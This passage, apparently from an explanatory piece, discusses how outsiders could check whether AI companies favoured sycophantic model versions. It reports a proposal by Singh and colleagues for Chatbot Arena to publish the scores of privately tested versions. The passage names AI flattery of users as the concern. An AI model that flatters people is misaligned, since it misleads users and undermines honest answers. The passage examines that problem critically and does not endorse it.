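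Most of this evidence comes from the companies and dates from 2025, so their methods may have changed. Outsiders can measure how sycophantic a released model is, but they can't compare it with the versions the company rejected. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the scores of all privately tested versions and limit each company to about three at a time. If companies also published the approval and sycophancy scores of every version they considered for a launch, outsiders could check whether the companies had favoured flattering versions.
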